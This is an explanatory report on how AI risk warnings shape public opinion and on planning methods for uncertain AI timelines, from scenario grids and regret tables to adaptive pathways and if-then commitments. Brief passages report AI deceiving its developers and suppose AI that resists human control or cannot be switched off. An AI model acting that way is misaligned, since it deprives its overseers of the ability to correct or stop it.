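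Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's threat to human existence, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

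The table shows how far people who had read about extinction differed from the control group. The earlier studies took place in February and May 2024, and the repeat, with 4,800 Americans, in June:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
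| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if none of the hypotheses were true, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 were still significant.

The −0.42 effect is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger repeat, the effect was slightly positive. Its figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop is probably very small. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

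This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about deepfakes or bias. But the critics also worry that legislators, editors and funders might spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem, and an experiment on ordinary readers can't show whether that happens. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

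### Hopeful and gloomy speeches

Stories about AI's benefits can change opinion too. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science Communication*, Americans read articles about either AI's benefits or its risks, and which article they read could influence their views of AI's effects on society.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured what people did as well as what they thought. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation that was optimistic (promising new jobs and higher productivity), pessimistic (predicting job losses and worse working conditions) or a balance of the two. The rest read no statement.

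In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

People could also choose to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign one by 3.0 and 3.5 points, while the pessimistic statement did not significantly change it. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential" is therefore true of only two of the three statements.

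About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's design, because the polling company allowed the petition link only at the end. Even so, relying on stated intentions would have overestimated action about fourteenfold. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups.

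### Which warning would make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared six themes directly by testing 18 short messages, three per theme, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and extinction came last.

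Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and want the public to demand AI regulation. That doesn't invalidate their ranking, which went against the message many people in their field prefer. But the method can only rank messages against each other. A person who would never sign anything still has to choose a "most compelling" message 15 times, so the winning message might not move anyone to act. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one, about AI as a therapist, pulled down the average for mental health.

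They offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages, but the experiment did not test any of them:

- People avoid reminders of death. But messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, and they did better.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them. But a warning that AI will soon take jobs depends on rapid progress too.
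- People respond to things that affect them personally. This fits the results best, although messages about children were also the second choice of people who had none.

A simpler explanation is that people may prefer warnings they believe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harm was less likely than present harms. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as two warnings about the same cyberattack, only one of which mentions deaths. They could then ask participants how likely the attack in each warning seemed.

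Trippenbach and colleagues also report a problem with their favourite theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | Concern | Support for policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Higher when the three warning groups were combined, but nearer dates did not raise it | No change | Not tested |
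| Hoes and Gilardi | Higher for extinction, no reliable change for present harms | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Battiston and colleagues | No change in the expected chance of losing one's own job | Higher after a pessimistic statement | No increase in willingness to sign |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Jobs most compelling, extinction least |

A person can become more worried about AI without becoming more supportive of a policy, perhaps because she already wanted it or doubts that it would work. She can also support a policy without giving it much thought when she votes. AI has low salience, meaning that people give it little importance compared with other issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did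 not name AI, only about 2% did both. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore only slightly more likely to name AI than everyone else, at roughly 7% (2 out of 27) compared with about 5% (4 out of 73).

The poll's headline says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Someone who can't pay for medical treatment may name health care and the cost of living but still care about AI.

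The experiments also measured only the effect of one more short text, since the control groups had already seen months of news about AI. Opinion can move much further over a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Nobody can say how much of this rise came from warnings and how much from using AI or hearing about layoffs.

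### Did September 2026 change the picture?

In September 2026, the warnings reached far more people than any experiment could. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Days later, Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

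Opinion moved much less than attention. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Its margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is about 4 points (3 × √2), so the 3-point rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the figure was 55% in March.

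Comparing polls from different pollsters can suggest conflicting trends. In October, Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. This is close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, which suggests that opinion had not changed. But it is lower than the 71% that YouGov found in May, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), which suggests that worry had fallen.

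Attitudes were also becoming more negative before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anyone comparing an autumn poll with one from 2024 could wrongly attribute the whole change to the September warnings.

National averages can hide opposite shifts in different groups, or a shift in only one group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A warning that persuades only one side could make AI a more partisan issue.

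AI did not become a leading election issue either. Gallup reported in late October that the economy, health care and the Iran war mattered most to voters (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). In May, the Free Systems essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicted that a real backlash would come only if unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people blamed AI. Its author admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but the polls so far do not contradict the prediction.

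Most people support AI regulation even though the issue has low salience. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. With support so high, another warning can't raise it much further.

The September polls fit the experiments fairly well, though they are a weaker test because they had no comparison group that missed the news. More frequent measurement would help. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that surveys American adults every day and publishes their answers. With daily answers, a researcher can see whether opinion jumped in the week of an announcement or was already moving, and whether it moved back.

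### Informing people is a different aim from persuading them

A campaigner wants to know whether a message made people support a policy, while someone trying to inform the public needs to know whether people understood it. For example, a reader who was certain that AI would take over by 2028 may worry less after learning that a well-known forecaster puts the chance well below 50%. People campaigning to stop AI would consider this a failure, even though the reader is better informed.

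The two aims conflict in Trippenbach and colleagues' advice. They want campaigns to talk about jobs and children partly because public pressure on these issues could lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Such a campaign can be truthful about jobs and children, but if its organisers are mainly worried about extinction and never mention it, their supporters won't know its main purpose.

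Researchers rarely check whether people understand what they read, and they should not assume it. Battiston and colleagues asked people questions about a statement they had just read, and only 59% answered everything without a mistake, even though they could go back to the text. People had to correct their answers before continuing, which was sensible for that experiment. But to test a message, it is better to record the first answer, because newspaper readers don't get corrected.

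Suppose an editor has to choose between two headlines about Kokotajlo's March forecast:

- A: "AI will match top experts by 2030, forecaster says"
- B: "Forecaster sees even odds of expert-level AI by 2030, but it could take until the 2050s"

She can show each headline to a different random group, take it away, and ask these questions:

1. In your own words, what did the headline say?
2. What would AI be able to do?
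3. What chance does the forecaster give of this happening by 2030?
4. What is the latest it could reasonably happen, according to the forecaster?
5. How sure does the forecaster seem, and what makes you think so?
6. When do you yourself expect it to happen, if ever?

The open question comes first so that readers can't take an answer from the other questions. The reader's own view comes last and gets a separate score, because someone can understand a forecast and still disagree with it. The editor should decide which answers count as correct before she sees any results. For example, she might accept anything from 45% to 55% for the third question.

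Here are some invented results from 200 readers of each headline:

| What readers understood | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| AI would match the best experts, not average workers | 62% | 60% |
| The chance by 2030 is about even | 15% | 55% |
| It could take until the 2050s | 4% | 50% |

Headline B is clearly better at conveying the odds, by 40 points with a margin of error of about 8. The two-point difference in the top row is well within its margin of error of nearly 10 points. The editor would need about 400 readers for each headline to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points.

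Even with headline B, four in ten readers misunderstood what AI would be able to do, and their answers to the open question may show why. If many of them took "expert-level" to mean "as good as a qualified professional", she can change the phrase to "AI as good as the world's best experts" and test the headline again on new readers.

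## Choosing plans that hold up whether AI comes early or late

A reader who understands that a forecaster sees a 50% chance of expert-level AI by 2030 still has to decide what to do. Planning for 2030 is a bad choice, even though it is the obvious one.

### Two ways to misuse an uncertain date

If a forecast is right, a plan that will be ready in the median year has an even chance of being ready too late. Planning for the most likely period instead doesn't help much. In March, Kokotajlo forecast that AI was most likely to match top experts during the next US presidential term, but he gave that only a 35% chance. As Ord argues in his Forethought essay, someone who acted as if that term were certain would be unprotected if AI came sooner and would waste the extra time if it came later.

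The date also affects the world the plan has to work in. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same technology, leading companies and US president as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have put some of those companies out of business, unemployment may be in double digits, and China may be ahead on chips because American export controls pushed it to build its own industry. A plan that depends on friendly contacts at one AI company could be valuable in 2028 but useless in 2035.

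Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them, like the mayor who ignores the volcano, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. Waiting is sensible when the answer will come in time to act on it, but Ord thinks this answer probably won't, which would leave governments time for little more than knee-jerk responses. The past year supports his view. Kokotajlo's group learned a great deal and revised its dates several times, yet in November its members could only put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

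### Scenario planning

Planners at the oil company Shell faced a similar problem half a century ago. Pierre Wack, who helped lead their work, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that business forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors had become more frequent and sometimes enormous since the early 1970s. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, credit him with observing that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most.

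Wack and his colleague Ted Newland instead told Shell's senior executives several plausible stories about how the world around the company might change. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), they had envisioned the oil crises of the 1970s to some extent beforehand, though prediction was never really the purpose.

To plan this way, planners first separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. Wack called the settled parts "predetermined elements", according to Futurescreening (2015), which summarises research on his private papers. For example, education officials already know roughly how many children will turn 18 in 2035, whatever happens with AI. The planners then build a few contrasting futures out of the uncertain parts and test each plan in all of them. Wack thought it was not enough to raise or lower one number, because nothing changes alone. If AI arrives in 2028 instead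 of 2035, laws, prices and public opinion will be different too.

Planners who want a ready-made set of futures can use the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing those that made no sense left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition also has five scenarios, but treats job loss as a separate, sixth uncertainty. None of the scenarios includes action by the British government, so officials can add the policy they want to test.

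The office also publishes a template for these tests, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024). It is a grid in which officials mark each policy in each scenario as "robust", "modify" or "will not work". Suppose the health service wants AI to read scans and schedule patients. It can sign a ten-year contract with one American supplier. Or it can sign a two-year contract that lets it change suppliers, and pay for staff to stay in practice without AI. The scenarios below are the office's, but the policies and verdicts are invented:

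| Scenario for 2030 | Ten-year contract | Two-year contract with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows and AI becomes cheap | Modify: the price is too high | Robust |
| Open Frontier: freely available models nearly match the best | Will not work: hospitals pay for what others get cheaply | Robust |
| Augmented Growth: AI advances, people supervise it and it is mostly safe | Robust | Robust |
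| Transformation Economy: AI replaces many workers and profits go abroad | Modify: one foreign firm has too much power | Modify: the price may jump at renewal |
| Take-Off: AI surpasses experts and resists human control | Will not work: hospitals can't switch it off | Modify: staff must be able to take over at once |

The shorter contract never fails outright, and the grid shows what to improve. Officials could negotiate a limit on price rises and hold regular drills in which hospitals work without AI.

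A grid like this can mislead people about how likely each scenario is. An official who sees a plan pass in four scenarios out of five and fail in Take-Off may assume that Take-Off has a 20% chance of happening, but the Government Office for Science deliberately gave no probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) also gave none in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their four scenarios range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at most things, and they concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule any out.

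Some of these scenarios are already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their lowest scenario AI stays at about its level at that time until 2030. AI has already passed that level. In Slow Burn, which came out in June 2026, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights, which is hard to reconcile with September's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. But organisations in Slow Burn also adopt AI slowly, which could still happen. A planner could keep the slow adoption and assume more capable AI.

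Even Shell had trouble turning scenarios into decisions. According to an article in strategy+business, the company made some very costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar storage facility in the North Sea hurt its reputation. People may also test their favourite policy too gently. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns officials about this bias and advises them to look for whatever might break the policy. It would help to give that job to someone who didn't write the policy.

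### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A handful of scenarios can easily miss the combination of events that would ruin a plan. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses computers to search through many more scenarios. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, and their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to work out how imperfect computer models could inform policy.

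Analysts normally use a model to describe their best estimate of the future and then choose a plan to fit. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, turn this around and start with the plan:

1. Propose one or more plans.
2. Run each plan through a large number of plausible futures.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

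A small invented example can be done by hand. A government puts £1 billion into a fund at the end of every year, starting in 2027. When AI arrives, it will pay £20,000 to each person who loses a job. Officials expect 200,000 people to lose their jobs at the end of 2032. The fund will then hold £6 billion and the payments will cost £4 billion, so the plan looks safe. The table shows how much money would be left, in billions of pounds, in that future and eleven others:

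| AI arrives at the end of | 100,000 jobs lost | 200,000 jobs lost | 400,000 jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| 2030 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2032 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| 2036 | +8 | +6 | +2 |

The fund runs short in four of the twelve futures. Covering 400,000 lost jobs would take £8 billion, which the fund won't hold until the end of 2034. If AI arrives in 2028, the fund can't cover even the 200,000 lost jobs that officials expect.

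The officials could revise the plan by arranging a standby loan of £6 billion, enough to cover the largest shortfall in the table. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a similar "safety valve" for climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. The officials should then test the new plan in harsher futures. If AI eliminated 800,000 jobs in 2028, the payments would come to £16 billion, and the government would be £8 billion short even with the loan.

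Nobody has had to agree on a probability so far. The officials need one only to decide whether an early or severe shock is likely enough to justify the cost of the loan. That question is much narrower than when AI will arrive, and people with very different timelines may answer it the same way. In his slides on the method, Lempert (2015) recommends using computers to help people discuss such choices rather than to dictate the conclusion.

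### Preparing for early arrival without giving up slow work

A government or a charity can also divide its money among projects suited to different arrival dates. Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

Suppose a funder puts the chance of early arrival at 20% and of late arrival at 80%. Few people have prepared for early arrival, so £1 million spent preparing for it would do 5 units of good if AI came early. The same amount spent preparing for late arrival would do 1 unit of good if AI came late. The expected benefits are 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the first million should go to early arrival, even though it is less likely. Once that million has paid for the easiest preparations, a second might do only 3 units of good if AI came early. Its expected benefit would be 0.2 × 3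 = 0.6, which is less than 0.8, so the second million should go to late arrival.

Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little of this hedging. He suspects people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival. They may then neglect work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as training students or founding a research field. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments seek their advice.

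Ord used to think he didn't have time to write another book before transformative AI arrived. A book needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. But in March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He should still choose the book over a quick project that was sure to finish in time if the book would be more than 1.25 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.8) before accounting for that risk.

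Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might put the chance of being too late at 50%, and the book would then have to be more than twice as valuable as the alternative. Some slow projects would pass even that test because, as Ord points out, a person's best option is quite often several times better than the next one. The calculation also treats unfinished work as worthless, which undervalues many projects. A research group founded in 2027 could be useful by 2029 even if it would have done its best work later.

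One person usually can't prepare for every timeline, so balancing work on early and late scenarios matters more for funders and career advisers, who influence what many people do. An individual may reasonably spend ten years on a slow project if enough others are preparing for transformative AI to arrive in 2028.

### Three plans and three dates

People can agree about what every plan would achieve and still choose different ones. In this invented example, a country has a fixed budget for protecting workers from AI and is considering three plans:

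- **Sprint:** spend everything on emergency payments and a crisis team that will be ready within a year.
- **Build:** spend everything on colleges and a new tax system, which will take many years to have their full effect.
- **Split:** spend half the budget on each.

The table shows how much harm each plan would prevent, in arbitrary units:

| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2034 | AI arrives in 2045 |
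|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Split | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Build | 20 | 70 | 100 |

Two forecasters advise the government. Ella gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Leo gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. To find a plan's expected value, multiply the harm it would prevent at each date by the probability of that date, then add the results. For Sprint, Ella's forecast gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 61. The full results are:

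| Plan | Expected value with Ella's forecast | Expected value with Leo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | **61** | 40 |
| Split | 55 | 58 |
| Build | 51 | **75** |

Ella should recommend Sprint and Leo should recommend Build. If the government can't decide which of them to believe, it can look at each plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If AI arrives in 2028, the best plan is Sprint, which prevents 90 units of harm. Split prevents 50, so its regret is 40.

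| Plan | Regret in 2028 | Regret in 2034 | Regret in 2045 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Split | 40 | 10 | 40 | **40** |
| Build | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Split has the smallest worst regret, although it is not the best plan for any of the dates or with either forecast. A government that chooses it will never do more than 40 units worse than it could have done. In exchange, it gives up an average of 6 units compared with the best plan if Ella's probabilities are right, and 17 if Leo's are.

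Being unsure which forecaster to believe is not enough to make Split the right choice. A minister who finds Ella and Leo equally convincing could average their probabilities, which gives 35%, 30% and 35%. Build then has the highest expected value at 63, compared with 56.5 for Split and 50.5 for Sprint. If she still prefers Split, it is because she cares more about avoiding a large mistake than about the average result. That is reasonable for a government that voters will judge on what actually happens, but she should give that as her reason.

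### How a remote possibility can decide the answer

Minimising the worst regret ignores probabilities, which is useful when nobody can agree on them, but it also lets a very unlikely future determine the choice. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future, in which AI arrives in 2028 and destroys far more jobs than anyone expected. Sprint would prevent 150 units of harm there, Split 60 and Build 20. Split's worst regret rises to 90 and Build's to 130, while Sprint's stays at 80, so Sprint becomes the choice whether the new future has a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance.

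Expected value is much less sensitive to such an addition. If Leo moves one percentage point of probability from the ordinary 2028 to the severe one, Sprint's expected value rises by only 0.6 units, and he still prefers Build by a wide margin.

Adding a plan can also change the answer, even if nobody would choose the new plan. With the original three dates, someone might propose putting the whole budget into an investment fund that is locked until 2045. The fund would prevent 150 units of harm if AI arrived then and none if AI arrived earlier. Because 150 is now the best possible result for 2045, the worst regrets become 130 for Sprint, 90 for Split, 70 for Build and 90 for the fund. Build replaces Split as the plan with the smallest worst regret, although neither plan has changed.

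People who want a particular answer could therefore get it by choosing which futures and plans to include. People can also leave something out by accident. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its five scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use. None of them combines very capable AI with slow adoption, although that combination resembles what has happened so far. Simulating thousands of futures does not solve this problem if they all contain the same assumption.

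A government can protect itself by asking people with opposing views to propose futures and plans, and by fixing the list before anyone runs the calculations. It can then remove one future at a time to see whether the answer changes. If the answer depends on the severe 2028 future, officials should discuss how plausible that future is, and they will need at least a rough probability after all.

### Agreeing on action while disagreeing about the odds

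Kokotajlo is well known for his early timelines and Ege Erdil for his late ones. Patel (2026) brought them together in a 27 November podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he thought they would.

According to Patel's summary, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. In the transcript, Erdil gives a slightly lower figure of 10–20% over the next three years.

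Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. If each better AI made much better use of the same resources, ten years of progress might take about six months. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards.

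Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo both think that their odds do not differ hugely and that people need a plan that makes sense in either case. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the explosion happened. It is worth taking if the chance of the explosion is above 5%, so both should want it. If it cost 35 units, the threshold would be 35%, and only Kokotajlo should want it. Their disagreement matters only for precautions whose threshold lies between their estimates.

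Whether to slow AI down may depend on when it will arrive. One part of the episode is titled "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause", while Kokotajlo says that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. But Patel mentions diplomacy with China as a point of agreement. If making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, it is unwise to antagonise a country that would have to sign it.

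*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looks for the same kind of agreement about jobs. It divides opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work over roughly the next decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it takes away.

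Supporters of the first two views could each point to a different test from March 2026. In one, expert judges rated AI's work at least as good as a professional's on 83% of tasks that take people about seven hours on average. In the other, the best AI reached a professional standard on only about 4% of freelance projects that take several days.

Tawil argues that two steps are worthwhile whichever camp is right. One is to collect better data. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, for example, but a yes or no does not show how much they use it or what for. The other is to pilot short training courses and wage insurance for the occupations most at risk. Wage insurance gives money to people who lose a job and find another that pays less. Research suggests that it raised the long-term earnings of Americans who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

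These proposals have weaknesses that the RAND method would expose. Wage insurance helps only people who find another job, so it would help least in the future that the alarmed camp fears, where there may be too few jobs. Training is hard to plan because technical courses have the best record, but technical jobs seem to be among the most exposed to AI. Tawil calls the two steps deliberately modest and wants researchers to identify in advance the conditions that should trigger stronger measures. Without those conditions, the three camps would have agreed on a plan that costs little in every future but is far too small for one of them.

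### When a plan gains in one future what it loses in another

Some plans cannot be made acceptable in every future. Slowing down AI could save everyone if it gives researchers time to prevent a catastrophe, but if AI would have been safe anyway, people could die waiting for a cure that the delay held up. Two people who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about which loss to risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI survey, finds this choice easy. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to wait an extremely long time to restart, because they would not forget something so valuable. If she is right, the worst regret from failing to slow down is large enough to decide the choice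 in favor of slowing down. But that assumes a slowdown would prevent the catastrophe, which it might not do if only one company stopped and its rivals carried on.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, supports a global pause but also wants a backup plan in case the race continues. Under that plan, safety-minded companies stay ahead of their rivals for as long as possible, then use that lead to do safety research just before superintelligence, when they have very advanced AI to help them. A safety-minded company that stopped on its own too early would lose its lead. Alexander thinks this would sacrifice the backup plan while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

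Three days later, Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its most advanced training and moves the staff to safety research and existing products. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training. Irving added a way out in case the original plan fails, much as the officials added a loan to their fund.

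One drawback of this way out is that even a short pause could use up most of the lead that Alexander's backup needs, since the leading companies in his examples are only two or six months ahead. The company would also have to judge whether its rivals were really following. In discussing agreements in which companies promise to pause if others do, Irving himself says that companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

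No calculation can settle how many months of delayed cures a government should accept for a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe. But whether the government slows AI development or lets it continue, it can publish what it expects to gain and lose in each future, so that people who would have chosen differently can see where they disagree.

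## Setting plans that change when agreed warning signs appear

A government that compares plans for 2028, 2034 and 2045 has to choose one before it knows which date is right. Instead, it can agree now on what it will do later and which observations will trigger those actions. Irving's pause, which a company ends if its rivals don't follow, is one such plan.

### A flood plan without a date

The Netherlands has planned its flood defences this way. In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there. According to ClimateChangePost, a website about adapting to climate change, the Dutch then spent about half a century strengthening dikes and building barriers and dams. Because such work takes decades, it has to start before anyone knows how far the sea will rise.

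*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method for such decisions and applied it to water management in the lower Rhine delta. Planners identify the conditions under which each possible action would no longer meet its objectives. A later chapter, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019), calls this the action's adaptation tipping point. The planners then work out which actions could follow it and draw the possible routes like a metro map, with points for changing lines.

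Here is a small map in table form, with invented figures:

| Action | Works until the sea has risen by | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present dikes | 40 cm | Higher dikes or a storm barrier |
| Build a storm barrier | 80 cm | Higher dikes or a dam with pumps |
| Raise the dikes | 100 cm | A dam with pumps |

The limits are set in centimetres of sea-level rise, not years. The present dikes will fail at 40 cm, which would take 80 years if the sea rises 5 mm a year and 20 years if it rises 20 mm a year. People who disagree about the speed can still agree on the 40 cm limit.

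The planners also need a signpost, which is a quantity they monitor (here, the sea level), and a trigger, which is the value at which a prepared action starts. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because building takes time. If raising the dikes takes 15 years, the sea will rise 7.5 cm during the work at the slower speed and 30 cm at the faster one, so the work must start at 32.5 cm if the rise is slow and at 10 cm if it is fast.

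Until then, the planners mostly have to keep their options open. For example, they can stop people from building houses beside a dike that may need widening. This costs little now, and without it, widening the dike later might be impossible.

### If-then commitments

Governments face a similar choice about AI. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma" in its February 2026 edition. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge described much the same problem in 1980, but the car took decades to become hard to control, and governments may have less time with AI.

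An if-then commitment is one way to act between these extremes. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or government promises to have certain protections in place if AI gains a particular dangerous ability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or, if necessary, its development. In one of his examples, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

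People can support such a promise without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help build a weapon should expect to give up very little by making it. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which abilities could serve as "tripwires", his word for the "if" half of the promise.

By then, sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and said they would publish frameworks of this kind. But people accept a trigger more easily when it seems far away. In 2020, many might have agreed that developers should stop if AI began to deceive them. AI has since done so many times, and developers have carried on. They may have had good reasons, but anyone relying on a promise about a future ability should ask what developers would have to give up to keep it once AI has that ability.

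### Why faster progress needs an earlier trigger

Suppose officials think AI could shut down the power grid once it can complete software projects that take an expert 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Backup controls would protect the grid but take 12 months to install. If the officials wait until AI reaches that level to start installing them, the grid will be exposed for a year.

To find the right trigger, they need to know how fast AI is improving. If the length of project it can complete doubles every *d* months, and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, there will be *L* ÷ *d* doublings during the work. The trigger is therefore:

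trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

With a danger level of 160 hours and 12 months of work, this gives:

| Months per doubling | Doublings during the work | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 160 ÷ 4 = 40 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 160 ÷ 8 = 20 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours |

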